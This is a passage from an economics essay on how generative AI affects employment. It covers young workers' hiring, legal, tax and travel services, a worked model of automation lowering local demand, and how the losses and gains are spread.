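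Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. This finding does not identify the cause, because the main version of the measure comes from Claude's consumer app, which people use at home as well as at work. A paralegal who asks Claude to draft a contract and a tenant who asks it to draft a letter to a landlord can both count as automating legal work. The measure does not show whether people previously paid someone else to do the tasks they now give to AI.

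ADP's sample is also poorly suited to detecting self-provision. It includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and no self-employed people. Small accountancy practices and solicitors working alone are more likely to depend on household customers than the large manufacturers and wholesalers that the sample over-represents.

Permanent hiring of young people in France has also fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office occupations fell by 28 per cent, and that jobs that are easier to do from home tend to be easier for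 AI to automate.

Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. Contracts also ended less often, so fewer hires did not mean a smaller workforce. A firm that usually hires and loses ten people a year stays the same size if both numbers fall to eight, but it hires two fewer young applicants. As in the American spending data, a firm whose customers have left to use AI themselves would count as an intensive user only if it used AI too.

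### Lawyers, tax preparers and travel agents

Industry employment figures more closely track the services that households might take over, but they combine work for households with work for businesses. American legal services employed about 1.2 million people in 2025, roughly as many as when ChatGPT was released. Employment therefore did not collapse, but households could still have shifted considerably toward doing their own legal work.

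Suppose a third of law firms' work comes from households, and households start doing a tenth of that work themselves. If staffing fell in proportion, firms would lose about 40,000 jobs, or 3.3 per cent of the total. A 5 per cent rise in work for businesses would offset that loss. Midsize American law firms, which mostly serve businesses, reported that their hours grew by about that much in late 2025. Total employment at law firms could therefore stay level even as solicitors who write wills lost clients and corporate lawyers gained them.

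Employment in tax preparation rises every winter and falls after the April deadline, so only comparisons between the same months of different years are useful. The industry's payroll count also leaves out general accountancy firms and self-employed preparers, who prepare many returns. The filing data are a better guide to whether clients are leaving, and they show that professionals submitted slightly more electronic returns in 2026 than in 2025. If preparers' employment fell while the number of returns they filed held steady, automation in their own offices would be a more likely cause than a loss of clients.

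Travel agencies had lost most of their simple bookings before chatbots existed. The pandemic then cut their employment sharply, and it was still recovering when ChatGPT came out. Any job growth since 2022 would mostly reflect the return of travel, so it would be weak evidence of whether people now plan trips with AI.

### How lost wages reduce local demand

When workers lose their jobs, they spend less in local shops and restaurants, which can lead to more job losses. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) presents a model in which this drop in spending makes automation spread further than firms themselves would like. Each service firm can keep a full team that works with AI or replace part of the team. A full team earns more from each dollar of sales, but the firm has to pay its wages even when business is slow.

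In a simplified version of the model, a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and pays $100,000 in wages. A firm that automates keeps 70 cents and pays $40,000. Keeping the team is more profitable only if sales exceed $300,000, the point at which the extra 20 cents per dollar of sales equals the extra $60,000 in wages.

| Firm's profit | Sales of $320,000 | Sales of $270,000 |
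|---|---|---|
| Keeps its team | $188,000 | $143,000 |
| Automates | $184,000 | $149,000 |

When every firm keeps its team, sales are $320,000 and no firm gains by automating. If they all automate, more money goes to an AI company elsewhere and less to local people. If the owners are local and residents spend half their income on local services, sales fall to about $270,000, and each firm earns $149,000 instead of $188,000. Every firm would be better off if they all rebuilt their teams, but a firm that did so alone would earn even less than $149,000.

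The trap occurs only in markets already close to the threshold. If sales had started at $400,000, the same proportional drop would leave them at about $338,000, and firms would still do better with their teams. Lower wages don't necessarily get the town out of the trap, because they make teams cheaper to hire but also leave workers with less to spend. The model is theoretical, and Banerjee and Wang do not estimate how many places are near the threshold.

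It also concerns firms that automate. Self-provision affects local spending differently because the customer keeps the saving. Suppose a family stops paying a local solicitor $300 and uses a $20 AI service instead. If it spends half of the remaining $280 nearby and half elsewhere, local businesses sell $160 less, while businesses elsewhere, including the AI service, sell $160 more. If it spends the whole $280 nearby, the town loses only $20 of sales. A free chatbot would make the loss smaller in both cases.

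This spending may create more jobs than it replaces. If law firms employ four people per $1 million of sales and restaurants employ twelve, moving $1 million from law firms to restaurants adds eight jobs. The restaurant jobs would probably pay less, and a laid-off paralegal might not want one or live near enough to take it. Total employment can therefore hold steady or rise while the people who lost their work remain worse off.

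Banerjee and Wang propose charging firms that automate and giving the money to firms that keep their teams, until the teams have recovered. That policy would do little about self-provision, such as a family writing its own will, because households would neither pay the charge nor receive the money.

### Who loses and who gains

The clearest losses so far are among freelance writers and translators, and young people seeking a first job in an occupation exposed to AI. Office support workers may also lose work. SemiAnalysis notes that 72 per cent of administrative workers in the United States are women, so automating administrative work would affect women disproportionately.

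Some losses occur in other countries. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on 30 Bangladeshis who work through online platforms. Sixteen said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and 13 of the 16 used it themselves. A graphic designer said a logo that once took three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. When an American firm stops hiring such a designer, the United States imports less design work and Bangladesh loses the income, but no American payroll shrinks.

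Freelancers who build AI systems have gained work, and experienced employees in occupations exposed to AI have mostly kept theirs. AI companies collect fees from providers, client firms and some households. The rest of the money saved by using AI goes to the owners or customers of firms that automate or take work in-house, and to families that do the work themselves.

The gains are spread thinly across many households, while the losses fall on a few people. If 1,000 families each save $100 after allowing for their time, they gain $100,000 in total, which might be one solicitor's salary. A solicitor who loses that income will notice, although none of the families is likely to notice much difference.
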